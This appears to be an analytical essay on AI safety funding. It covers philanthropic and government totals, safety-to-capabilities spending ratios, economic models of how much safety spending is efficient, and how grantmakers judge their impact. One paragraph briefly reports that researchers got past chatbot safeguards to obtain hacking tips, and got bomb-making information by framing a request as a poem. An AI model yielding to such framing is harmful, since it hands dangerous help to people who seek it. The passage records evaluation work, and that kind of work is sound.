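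The table gives a rough yearly total for 2026. The five-year period for the UK institute and the ten AI Forge projects are assumptions.

| Source | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four AI companies | $224 million | 373 people at $600,000 each |
| UK AI Security Institute | $96 million | £360 million over five years |
| NVIDIA's gift to UK research | $50 million | Computing, at NVIDIA's valuation |
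| AI Forge | $20 million | Ten projects at $2 million each |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million | Funding for 2026 |
| **Total** | **$400 million** | |

The $400 million total leaves out the Alignment Project, the new money in the British Budget, public support for LawZero and ordinary university research. It is still more than two-thirds of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025, but only about 18% of the combined total for 2026, because Manifund expects philanthropy to provide $1.85 billion that year. If each company researcher cost $3 million, the share would be about 41%.

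Philanthropy therefore still seems to be the largest source of money for work on severe AI risks, and its share may have risen since 2023. The comparison with 2023 is rough because Manifund's figures cover policy and training as well as research.

### What company and government money leaves undone

Companies are most likely to pay for safety research that improves their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI's researchers helped develop it as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it later made chatbots much more useful. Once companies could profit from it, donors had little reason to fund its refinement. Companies don't have the same profit motive to fund research that might stop a product's release.

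Donors also can't assume that a company which pays for a kind of research this year will still pay for it next year, because company priorities can change quickly. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). If Olson's count is right, OpenAI had about 200 people working on safety in March 2026, but she may have used a broader definition of safety work.

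Outsiders also find a company's own tests less convincing than independent ones. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, says companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its researchers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Outside academics find faults too, including a group in Italy that got a model to give bomb-making information by putting the request in a poem.

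When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it acknowledged that outside teams could pursue ideas that didn't fit one company's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The Alignment Project's grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and OpenAI says it doesn't influence which projects get them.

Most of this supports funding from outside the companies, but that funding need not be charitable. The UK institute provides outside scrutiny with public money, and it had early access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. But it has no power to regulate, companies don't tell it how they train their best models, and it keeps much of its research private. Most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, far less than they could at an AI company.

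A charity could publish findings that a government would keep secret, criticise the government's own use of AI, and offer higher salaries. Public money has probably made general testing of new models less neglected than it was in 2023, at least in Britain. It has probably done less for work that governments find awkward or can't hire people to do.

### Comparing safety with capabilities

People who still consider the field neglected often compare spending on safety with spending on making AI systems more powerful. The 373 people in Olson's count are 3.4% of the four companies' roughly 11,000 employees. Olson calls the investment in safety roles a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat points out that the count has no clear definition of safety work. The count also excludes people who spend only part of their time on safety.

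The gap is wider when measured in money, because training models takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to train models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, based on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. The training cost was about seven times what all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. If all 373 safety staff had worked at Anthropic, at a cost of $600,000 each, they would have accounted for 2.3% of its expenses.

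These are probably the most useful figures available, though they don't give a ratio for the whole industry. Some training makes a model safer as well as more capable, and the $600,000 may leave out much of the computing that safety teams use.

Globaia gives much larger ratios, saying that for every dollar spent on making AI safer, between 200 and 1,200 go towards making it more powerful, depending on the method. Applied to Manifund's figure of $566 million for 2025, those ratios would imply capabilities spending of $113 billion to $679 billion. Reaching the upper end would require including a large part of the world's spending on data centres, many of which serve customers rather than train new models.

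Safety's share of research is even harder to measure. Lennart Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model classify each one by its title. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic.

Readers quickly found problems. Finke's program had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Companies also keep most of their work on improving leading models secret, so published research can make safety look like a bigger part of their effort than it is. DeepMind's figure is distorted in a different way, because the company publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models. One commenter thought only unpublished data could answer the question. Finke himself called the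 result an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully related to what he wanted to know.

Even an accurate ratio between safety and capabilities spending would be hard to interpret. If AI companies halved their spending on computing, the ratio would improve without anyone doing more safety research. Capabilities spending also produces the better models that safety researchers use. The ratio is more worrying if each new generation of models brings new dangers that researchers have to understand before its release. Safety work would then need to grow along with capabilities, and the field could be falling behind even with several times more money than before.

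### The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

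This view appeals partly because present harms have identifiable victims. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a researcher can measure the bias, propose a remedy and see whether it works. Nobody can yet test a method for controlling superhuman AI on an actual superhuman system. Rules on disclosure and independent audits may also prepare governments for worse dangers later, so donors can start with present harms without dismissing catastrophic risk.

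Other critics object to the people who set the field's priorities. Campos and Schiff cite a 2023 complaint by Lazar and Nelson that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and they trace this partly to the influence of the rationality community. They add that people in the field focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems. Donors and researchers with similar backgrounds may well overrate the dangers that interest them and underrate the ones they are unlikely to suffer.

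Present harms from AI now have their own large philanthropic programme. In October 2025, ten US foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative covering democracy, education, labour, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the foundations' aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology. A foundation can support that aim without thinking catastrophic risk gets too much money.

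Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for the first grantees and $10 million set aside for an open call. The grants in Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title include $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to train journalists to report on AI and $500,000 for TechEquity to hold technology companies to account for their economic effects. MacArthur separately announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the initiative.

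If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will give about $100 million a year. Manifund's funders gave more than five times that in 2025 and expect to give about eighteen times as much in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three and a half times Humanity AI's yearly amount. Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on present harms, but the gap is large enough to make the critics' complaint about philanthropic priorities plausible.

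But moving money from one cause to the other would be difficult. If Good Ventures gave less to alignment research, it would not necessarily give more to work on biased hiring programs, and the Ford Foundation would probably never have spent its grants to worker groups on alignment research. The two causes compete more directly for the attention of journalists and legislators.

Governments pay more attention to present harms than the philanthropic figures suggest. Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategies very commonly have large sections on ethics. Spending can follow different priorities, however. The British plan gives the AI Security Institute another £120 million and provides £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare.

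Some work serves both causes. An independent auditor with access to a company's models could test whether they show racial bias and whether they help with biological weapons, and both communities want more such auditing. People adding up AI safety funding would differ on whether to include a grant for that auditor. McAleese, for example, would leave out the part for work on bias.

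## How much funding would be efficient

Some economists have tried to estimate how much funding AI safety should receive, based on what people would pay to avoid an early death. Donors more often ask whether another dollar would do more good in AI safety than elsewhere, and some compare the field's funding with that of a better-funded cause, usually climate change.

### What people would pay to remove the risk

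US government agencies judge safety rules with a figure called the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that figure to AI. If AI has a 1% chance of killing a person whose life is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100,000 to her (1% of $10 million). US GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 6–12% of income a year. Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out that Americans accepted a loss of nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about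 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 would be the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore builds a model in which money removes only part of it. A typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for one period, after which humanity either survives or doesn't. She should keep spending on safety until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in a better chance of survival. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

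*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For his main results, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on safety. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

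| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, and the efficient level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs gave at least 1% of GDP, 33% gave zero, and fewer than 2% fell in between. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is almost 170 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

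### How much depends on whether the money works

The main result is inconsistent with Jones's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. The best policy in the model, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

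The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as a single period but expresses the value of a life in years of consumption. This makes survival look ten times too valuable compared with the spending.

Correcting the mismatch greatly changes the answer. In the main case, spending a year's GDP reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25,000 to a person whose share of the cost is $85,000. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but still only about 41 cents each. Someone who accepted these inputs and cared only about her own life should therefore want no spending.

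Other reasonable inputs again justify large spending. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the first dollar would return about $2, and the best amount to spend would be about 8% of GDP a year. Even with a 1% risk, counting one future generation, as in the last row of the table, would justify spending 2–3% of GDP. The case for spending at least 1% of GDP is therefore still good for people who think the risk is several percent or who care about those born later, but it is much less robust than Jones's results suggest.

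Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would reduce the risk. Jones tried values from 0% to 99% of the removable part and used 50% as his main case. His formula also makes returns fall so slowly that the hundredth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first. In practice, funders would probably support the best people and ideas first, so the first few billion dollars could achieve far more than the model implies. The model is therefore a poor guide to what another dollar would do at today's level of spending.

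In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are much more hopeful about what money can do. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI killing at least 5 billion people at about 1.85% per decade. That gives each American about a 1% risk of dying in such a disaster over that decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

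They propose a set of US government measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost of the measures.

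In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption is 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much, and their best guess is five times larger still. Both papers start with a risk of death of about 1% and similar values for a life, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room in their chapter to defend the 0.1 points fully. The assumption is easier to accept for vaccines and disease monitoring, which have long track records, than for research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

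They think AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over the decade, about 3% of the costs they list in their plan. By their cautious method, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of disaster by about 1 in 65,000. Philanthropists already give more than $1 billion a year, so this calculation supports spending on today's scale more clearly than spending hundreds of billions. But the $10 billion is a rough cost for particular measures, and more might be worth spending if other good projects remained.

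This argument, unlike many about extinction, doesn't depend on people who may live thousands of years from now. About 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on the distant future because overwhelming concern for it would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

Other economic models also have to assume that safety work is effective, or leave the question out. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction in their results table is about 0.28% if extra wealth matters little to people who are already rich, and about 45% if people keep valuing each doubling of their wealth equally. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far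 too little on safety. Their calculation gives reasons to want the risk gone, but it doesn't show how much a research grant would reduce it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. In his scenario, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety researchers, mostly early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan describes these figures as results of a scenario built from judgements about risk, not estimates of real probabilities.

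*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's also takes for granted that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. Anyone who doubts this would use a lower risk in the calculation, which reduces the amount worth spending.

### Why charities can't aim for the social optimum

One percent of US GDP would make little sense as a fundraising target, even if it were the right amount for society. According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025), foundations and individuals worldwide gave about $885 billion to all causes in 2023. Jones's $310 billion is about a third of that.

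Much of the spending in these models also couldn't be given as a grant. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost business. Building AI more slowly would have the same kind of cost, which governments and companies can decide to bear but charities can't. Donors can't move a company's computing power from customers to safety research, as happens in Gan's scenario. Jones suggests that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for safety research.

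Donors also have different alternatives from governments. When a government taxes people to fund safety research, it takes money they would have spent on themselves, so a project that returns $2 of benefit per dollar is worth funding. A donor who could get $10 of benefit per dollar from malaria control should turn the same project down. She needs to know whether AI safety does more good per dollar than other charities, not just whether its benefits exceed its costs.

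### The rule of equal returns

A donor who supports several causes does the most good when her next dollar would do the same amount of good in each. Coefficient Giving uses this principle for its own budgets. Let *V*(*S*) be the good a cause does with total funding *S*, and *V*′(*S*) the good done by the next dollar. For two causes, the rule is *V*₁′(*S*₁) = *V*₂′(*S*₂). If the next dollar would do 3 units of good in AI safety and 2 in malaria control, moving a dollar from malaria control to AI safety gains 1 unit.

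*S* includes everyone's money, so when a new donor starts giving, every other donor's next dollar usually does less good, even if their own giving stays the same.

The rule also applies between donors who have the same aims. If one donor's weakest grant does 1 unit of good per dollar while another donor can't afford a project that would do 3, moving money from the first donor to the second would do more good. The rule needn't hold between donors with different aims. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now and someone who cares mainly about the far future can disagree about a grant's value even if they agree on what it will achieve.

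To use the rule, a donor has to assume how quickly returns fall. One common assumption is that every doubling of funding adds the same amount of good. The value of spending *S* on a cause is then *k* ln(*S*), where *k* is larger for bigger problems and for fields with more good projects. The next dollar is worth *k*/*S*. Two causes are in balance when *k*₁/*S*₁ equals *k*₂/*S*₂, so each should get money in proportion to its *k*. If *k* is three times as large for AI safety as for malaria control, and donors have $4 billion for the two, they should give $3 billion to AI safety and $1 billion to malaria control.

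### What a sixfold rise does to the next dollar

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building are on course to rise from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. If these commitments were the field's only money and *k* stayed the same, the good done by the next dollar would fall from *k*/168 to *k*/1,000, or about one sixth of its 2024 level.

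The extra money would still do a lot of good. A sixfold rise is a little more than two and a half doublings, and each doubling does as much good as the one before. But each doubling also costs more. Going from $168 million to $336 million costs $168 million, while going from $500 million to $1 billion costs $500 million.

Manifund's figures show funding for the whole field rising about 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026, so the problem remains when other funders are included, although multi-year grants reduce it a little.

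However, opportunities have changed, and returns may not fall at exactly the rate the logarithm implies. The table shows what the next dollar would be worth in 2026, as a percentage of its 2024 value, after funding growth from $168 million to $1 billion.

| Value of the next dollar | Opportunities unchanged | Opportunities tripled | Opportunities up sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly, *k*/√*S* | 41% | 123% | 246% |
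| Logarithmic case, *k*/*S* | 17% | 50% | 101% |
| Falls quickly, *k*/(*S*√*S*) | 7% | 21% | 41% |

There is good evidence that opportunities have grown. Zvi Mowshowitz saw an increase in strong applications up to 2025, and Coefficient's technical team believed that its impact per dollar held up as it expanded. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it expected to keep turning down good proposals. A shorter time until transformative AI would also raise *k*, because work that helps within a year or two would become more valuable.

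Most of this evidence is from 2025 or earlier, when there was much less money, and much of it comes from the people making the grants. Some of the new money also pays for things other than new projects. For example, Coefficient has encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries and more computing. This may be sensible, but raising a laboratory's salaries by half doesn't increase its research by half. A sixfold rise in opportunities within two years would be remarkable. An additional dollar probably does less good in late 2026 than in 2024, though perhaps not dramatically less.

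Giving to AI safety can still be worthwhile after the return falls. If the next dollar did ten times as much good there as in the best alternative in 2024, it would still do 1.7 times as much after a sixfold fall. If it did only three times as much in 2024, it would now do half as much, and the money should go elsewhere. Donors disagree about the starting point by more than a factor of six, so they can't all decide whether to keep giving based on growth alone.

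In politics, an extra dollar can do harm, which none of the formulas in the table allow for. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to take large sums for AI policy. If donors push too much money through them, he expects opponents to unite and politicians to become suspicious. He says heavy spending by the AI industry has already made some candidates avoid the subject. He proposes building a wider range of groups before the money arrives. A donor who accepts his argument might think that AI policy as a whole needs more money but that its best-known groups already have enough.

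### Grants that are two to five times as good

Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. This claim is about which donors fund which projects, so it is not evidence that the field needs more money.

Suppose Good Ventures' weakest AI safety grants do 1 unit of good per dollar, and a conservative policy group that it won't fund could do 3. Moving $10 million from those grants to the policy group would do 20 million more units of good without any increase in total funding. Such a gap would mean that donors have divided the work badly, whatever the field's total funding.

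To find out whether the total is too small, a donor has to compare those weakest grants with grants to other causes. If the best alternative outside AI does half a unit per dollar, both the policy group and Good Ventures' weakest grants deserve more money. If it does 2 units, the policy group deserves more, but the weakest AI grants should be cut. If it does 4, the alternative is a better use of money than even the policy group. Coefficient's range of 2–5 is compatible with all three cases.

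The claim still matters to an outside donor, because she can't make Good Ventures change its mind. If she has already decided to give to AI safety, she should choose projects that Good Ventures passes over. But she might discount the advantage somewhat, because Good Ventures may have turned a group down expecting the grant to damage its own reputation or its other grantees. It is easy to leave such harm out of an estimate of what the group would achieve. Coefficient gave no calculation for its range.

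The range was also for October 2025, and other funders have grown faster than Coefficient since then. By Manifund's figures, they grew by a factor of about 5.4 between 2025 and 2026, while Coefficient grew by a factor of 2.4. In the logarithmic case, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by a factor 2.2 times larger for the other funders' projects than for Coefficient's. That would have shrunk an advantage of 2–5 times to 0.9–2.3 times.

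That estimate assumes that opportunities grew equally for both and that the new money went to the kinds of projects Good Ventures avoids, but much of it probably didn't. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the increase, and nothing suggests that it prefers conservative think tanks. The advantage has probably disappeared for some projects and survived for others, especially those that need a particular kind of donor. A new donor in late 2026 would do better to ask who else has turned a project down, and why, than to rely on an average from the year before.

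### The comparison with climate change

Coefficient Giving estimates that AI safety gets about a twentieth as much money as climate work. The estimate compares AI safety giving in 2024 with the roughly $9–15 billion that donors gave to limit climate change in 2023, which implies that AI safety got $450–750 million. That is far more than Coefficient's own $168 million, so the estimate must include a lot of other giving, such as policy grants and other donors' money.

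The table compares newer figures for both causes. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that donors gave $11.7–18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide. The AI safety totals are from Manifund.

| Climate giving | AI safety giving | Climate giving as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $9–15 billion in 2023 | Coefficient's estimate for 2024 | about 20 |
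| $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | $566 million in 2025 | 21–33 |
| $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | 6–10 |

The second multiple is higher than the first even though AI safety funding was growing quickly, which suggests that Coefficient's estimate counted more kinds of giving than Manifund's table does. The last multiple is probably a little low because the climate figure is two years older than the AI safety figure. ClimateWorks's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports early signs that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. If climate giving were 20% higher by 2026, the multiple would be about 8–12. Either way, the gap has roughly halved since Coefficient's call, mostly because AI safety funding has grown.

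Ratios like these are weak evidence of underfunding, partly because philanthropy has a different role in each cause. Companies can make money from solar panels and batteries, and Menon and Dooley put global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025. Climate donors add less than 1% to that, and much of their work is influencing how others spend. AI safety has no comparable commercial market. If the comparison included all money spent on each cause, including by companies and governments, the ratio would be nearer 1,000 than 10. Neither ratio shows how much good another grant would do.

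Climate funding is also not known to be at the right level. ClimateWorks wants it to grow, and finds that more than 70% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region goes to the United States and Europe. AI safety could be underfunded even with as much money as climate change if climate change gets too little, or have enough with a tenth as much if climate donors already give more than can be used well.

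Under the rule of equal returns, the ratio of climate funding to AI safety funding does little to settle where a donor should give. In the logarithmic case, if climate gets 20 times as much money, the next dollar does more good in AI safety when its *k* is more than 5% of climate's. If climate gets 8 times as much, the threshold is 12.5%. A donor who thinks the two problems are equally large and equally easy to work on should choose AI safety in both cases, while one who thinks AI risk is mostly imaginary should still choose climate. Whether the ratio is 8 or 20 matters only to a donor whose estimate is between 5% and 12.5%.

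## Whether donors can learn what their grants achieved

Most estimates of what another dollar would do for AI safety come from the people who make the grants. In some fields, funders eventually learn from results that their estimates were wrong. Campos and Schiff explain that this seldom happens in AI safety, because an extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to learn from it. If no catastrophe happens, donors still can't easily tell whether their grants helped to prevent one.

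Suppose a donor's grants, if they work, cut the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from 5% to 4%, which would be an enormous success. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 96% if the grants worked and 95% if they did nothing. If no catastrophe happens, a donor who began 50% confident that the grants would work should end up 50.3% confident that they did.

Funders therefore look for indirect signs of success, and which signs they choose depends on how they view the danger. Some people in the field think OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks more seriously than their competitors do, while others blame them for speeding AI up. The first group counts it as a success when a graduate of a training programme joins Anthropic, but the second may consider it a loss. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its core programmes because it seriously doubted that the programme had done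 more good than harm.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Even when a grantee clearly achieves something, it might have happened without the grant. A grant's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If Alice uses a grant to solve a problem that ten other teams are working on, one of them might have solved it soon afterwards anyway.

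Campos and Schiff's main example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money contributed substantially to OpenAI's success, and so helped speed up AI and increase the danger. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else. They say the grant hardly affected the pace of AI, but may have given Open Philanthropy more say in how OpenAI approached safety. Campos and Schiff cite Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, for this reply.

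OpenAI's record since the grant can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the company succeeded. They disagree about what would have happened without the grant. If other donors would have replaced the $30 million, as the grant's defenders argue, its benefit must have come from Open Philanthropy's influence rather than from what the money bought. Defenders therefore need to show that this influence made OpenAI more careful. Critics need to show that the money made powerful AI arrive sooner, and that even a short acceleration does serious harm.

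It is easier to judge what would have happened without a grant when the grantee had no other potential funder. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says funders such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Founders' testimony, as in the case of Theorem, is useful evidence, but grantees have reasons to give a funder too much credit.

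### What malaria funders can measure

A funder of malaria nets gets much better information than a funder of AI safety. The *Metrics Report 2025* from GiveWell, a group that looks for the most cost-effective charities, describes a surveyor in Uganda going house to house to check whether families still have and use their nets, and what condition the nets are in. If the nets have disappeared, the funder knows the programme has gone wrong. The funder can also check malaria deaths, and if it misjudged one programme, it can move its money to another.

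Coefficient Giving funds both global health and AI safety. Its largest global health grant of 2024 was for clean drinking water. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) cites a GiveWell review that found that chlorinating water reduces deaths among children under five by 12%. He gives no comparable figure for the roughly $50 million that went to technical AI safety research in 2024.

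For AI safety, Coefficient Giving instead cites signs that people use its grantees' work. National AI safety institutes have adopted Cybench, a Stanford test of hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, a test of biological knowledge, to check new models before release. This is some of the best evidence available, because the institutes could have spent their time on other work. But it doesn't show that a test result ever changed a company's decision, or that the institutes would otherwise have lacked a similar test.

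Citations are weaker evidence. Newspapers, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have all cited Epoch AI's data, so people evidently find it useful. But a minister can cite a chart to support a decision she has already made, and a briefing may change an official's mind without ever being cited.

Job placement rates can overstate a programme's effect. Many of the 80% of MATS alumni who work in AI safety were probably already trying to enter the field. If 60 of every 100 alumni would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added 20 workers, not 80. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of how many alumni would have found these jobs without the programme.

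A count of policy meetings shows that a group has access to officials, but not whether the officials listened. Groups can also easily inflate the count. One grantmaker worried that if funders rewarded meetings with Congress, groups would schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff.

Feedback has improved most for technical research. Berger expects newer models to let researchers test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour and try out countermeasures. A team that builds a monitor can measure in experiments how often it catches a model misbehaving, though it may fail on a much more capable model. People who write policy papers can't run an equivalent experiment.

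### The case for written scoring criteria

The former head of the Center for AI Policy, who thought funders favoured research over advocacy, was also troubled by this lack of feedback. He argued that AI governance funders can't learn by trial and error as malaria funders can, so they should borrow good procedures from more experienced foundations.

In his census of staff at five large funders, none of the people making AI safety grants appeared to have been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. One had spent a decade at a mainstream charity in a role that was probably mostly fundraising, three had a few years' experience as team leaders or front-line staff at nonprofits, and two had briefly held other charity jobs. He sent the five funders his findings a week before publication. He says their corrections didn't change his conclusion that the funders judged most governance proposals without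 written criteria.

He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as they had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising clients' incomes. Everyone could see the scores. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but to let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

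His evidence about the funders came largely from rejection letters. Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about his group's political skills and said its counterfactual impact fell short of an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, but gave no scores. Longview said only that it had found more promising opportunities. These letters show how little applicants learn, but they are weaker evidence of how funders decide. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. The critic was also a disappointed applicant whose group had closed for lack of money.

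A scoring system would probably make decisions more consistent and save applicants from writing hopeless proposals. It would also expose some of a funder's biases, since a grantmaker who simply liked an applicant would have to justify the score. But the scores wouldn't show whether the funder was awarding points for the right things. A homelessness funder can award points for apartments, which are a large part of the goal, but an AI policy funder that gave 8 points for meetings with senators would still have to guess what those meetings were worth.

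### Why some funders expect most grants to fail

Many funders in the field practise *hits-based giving*, accepting many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this to venture capital, where a few successful startups pay for the rest. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund's money as "tolerant of failure".

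If one grant in 20 does 100 units of good and the others do nothing, the average is 5 units per grant, which beats a safer portfolio in which every grant does 2. But a funder who makes 20 of the risky grants has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of having no large successes and looking incompetent. Even after 100 grants, there is about a 12% chance of two or fewer successes, and a funder with a success rate of only 2% would average two. It therefore takes a long time for track records to become informative, even when everyone can recognise a success.

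Scoring systems can screen out such projects. The student project that became MATS would have earned few points for its record or staff. Averaging reviewers' ratings can have the same effect. The Long-Term Future Fund had its managers rate proposals from −5 to +5, and by 2025 a proposal needed an average above 2.9 to pass. A proposal rated 5, 2 and 1 would have averaged about 2.7 and failed, even though one manager gave it the top score. It would have passed under the fund's older threshold of 2.0 to 2.5.

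Funders can also use hits-based giving to excuse any number of failures. A commenter on one review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants suggested that funders label grants as long shots before making them, so that nobody could add the label after a grant failed. Funders could also say beforehand what would count as a hit.

A manager at the fund once suggested rating projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such calculations were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to use qualitative judgement. The critic replied that people who can't estimate a project's value even to the nearest factor of ten don't know enough to choose between projects. That goes too far, because an experienced biologist can often tell which of two cancer laboratories is better without knowing how many lives either will save. The argument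 is stronger when funders compare a laboratory with a lobbying group, because they then need some common scale.

### Reviews of old Long-Term Future Fund grants

The most systematic published review is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He reviewed 23 grants from two rounds, all at least two years old, by briefly searching Google and two web forums for what each recipient had produced. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Not all the grants were for AI safety.

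| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

About 41% of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. The figure would be 76% if every project about which there was very little information had also done that well. Sempere at first suspected that those projects had failed, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. People who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better than newcomers.

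The ratings compare each project with expectations, not with other uses of the money. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI, received a $39,000 grant, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, which he thought probably mattered most.

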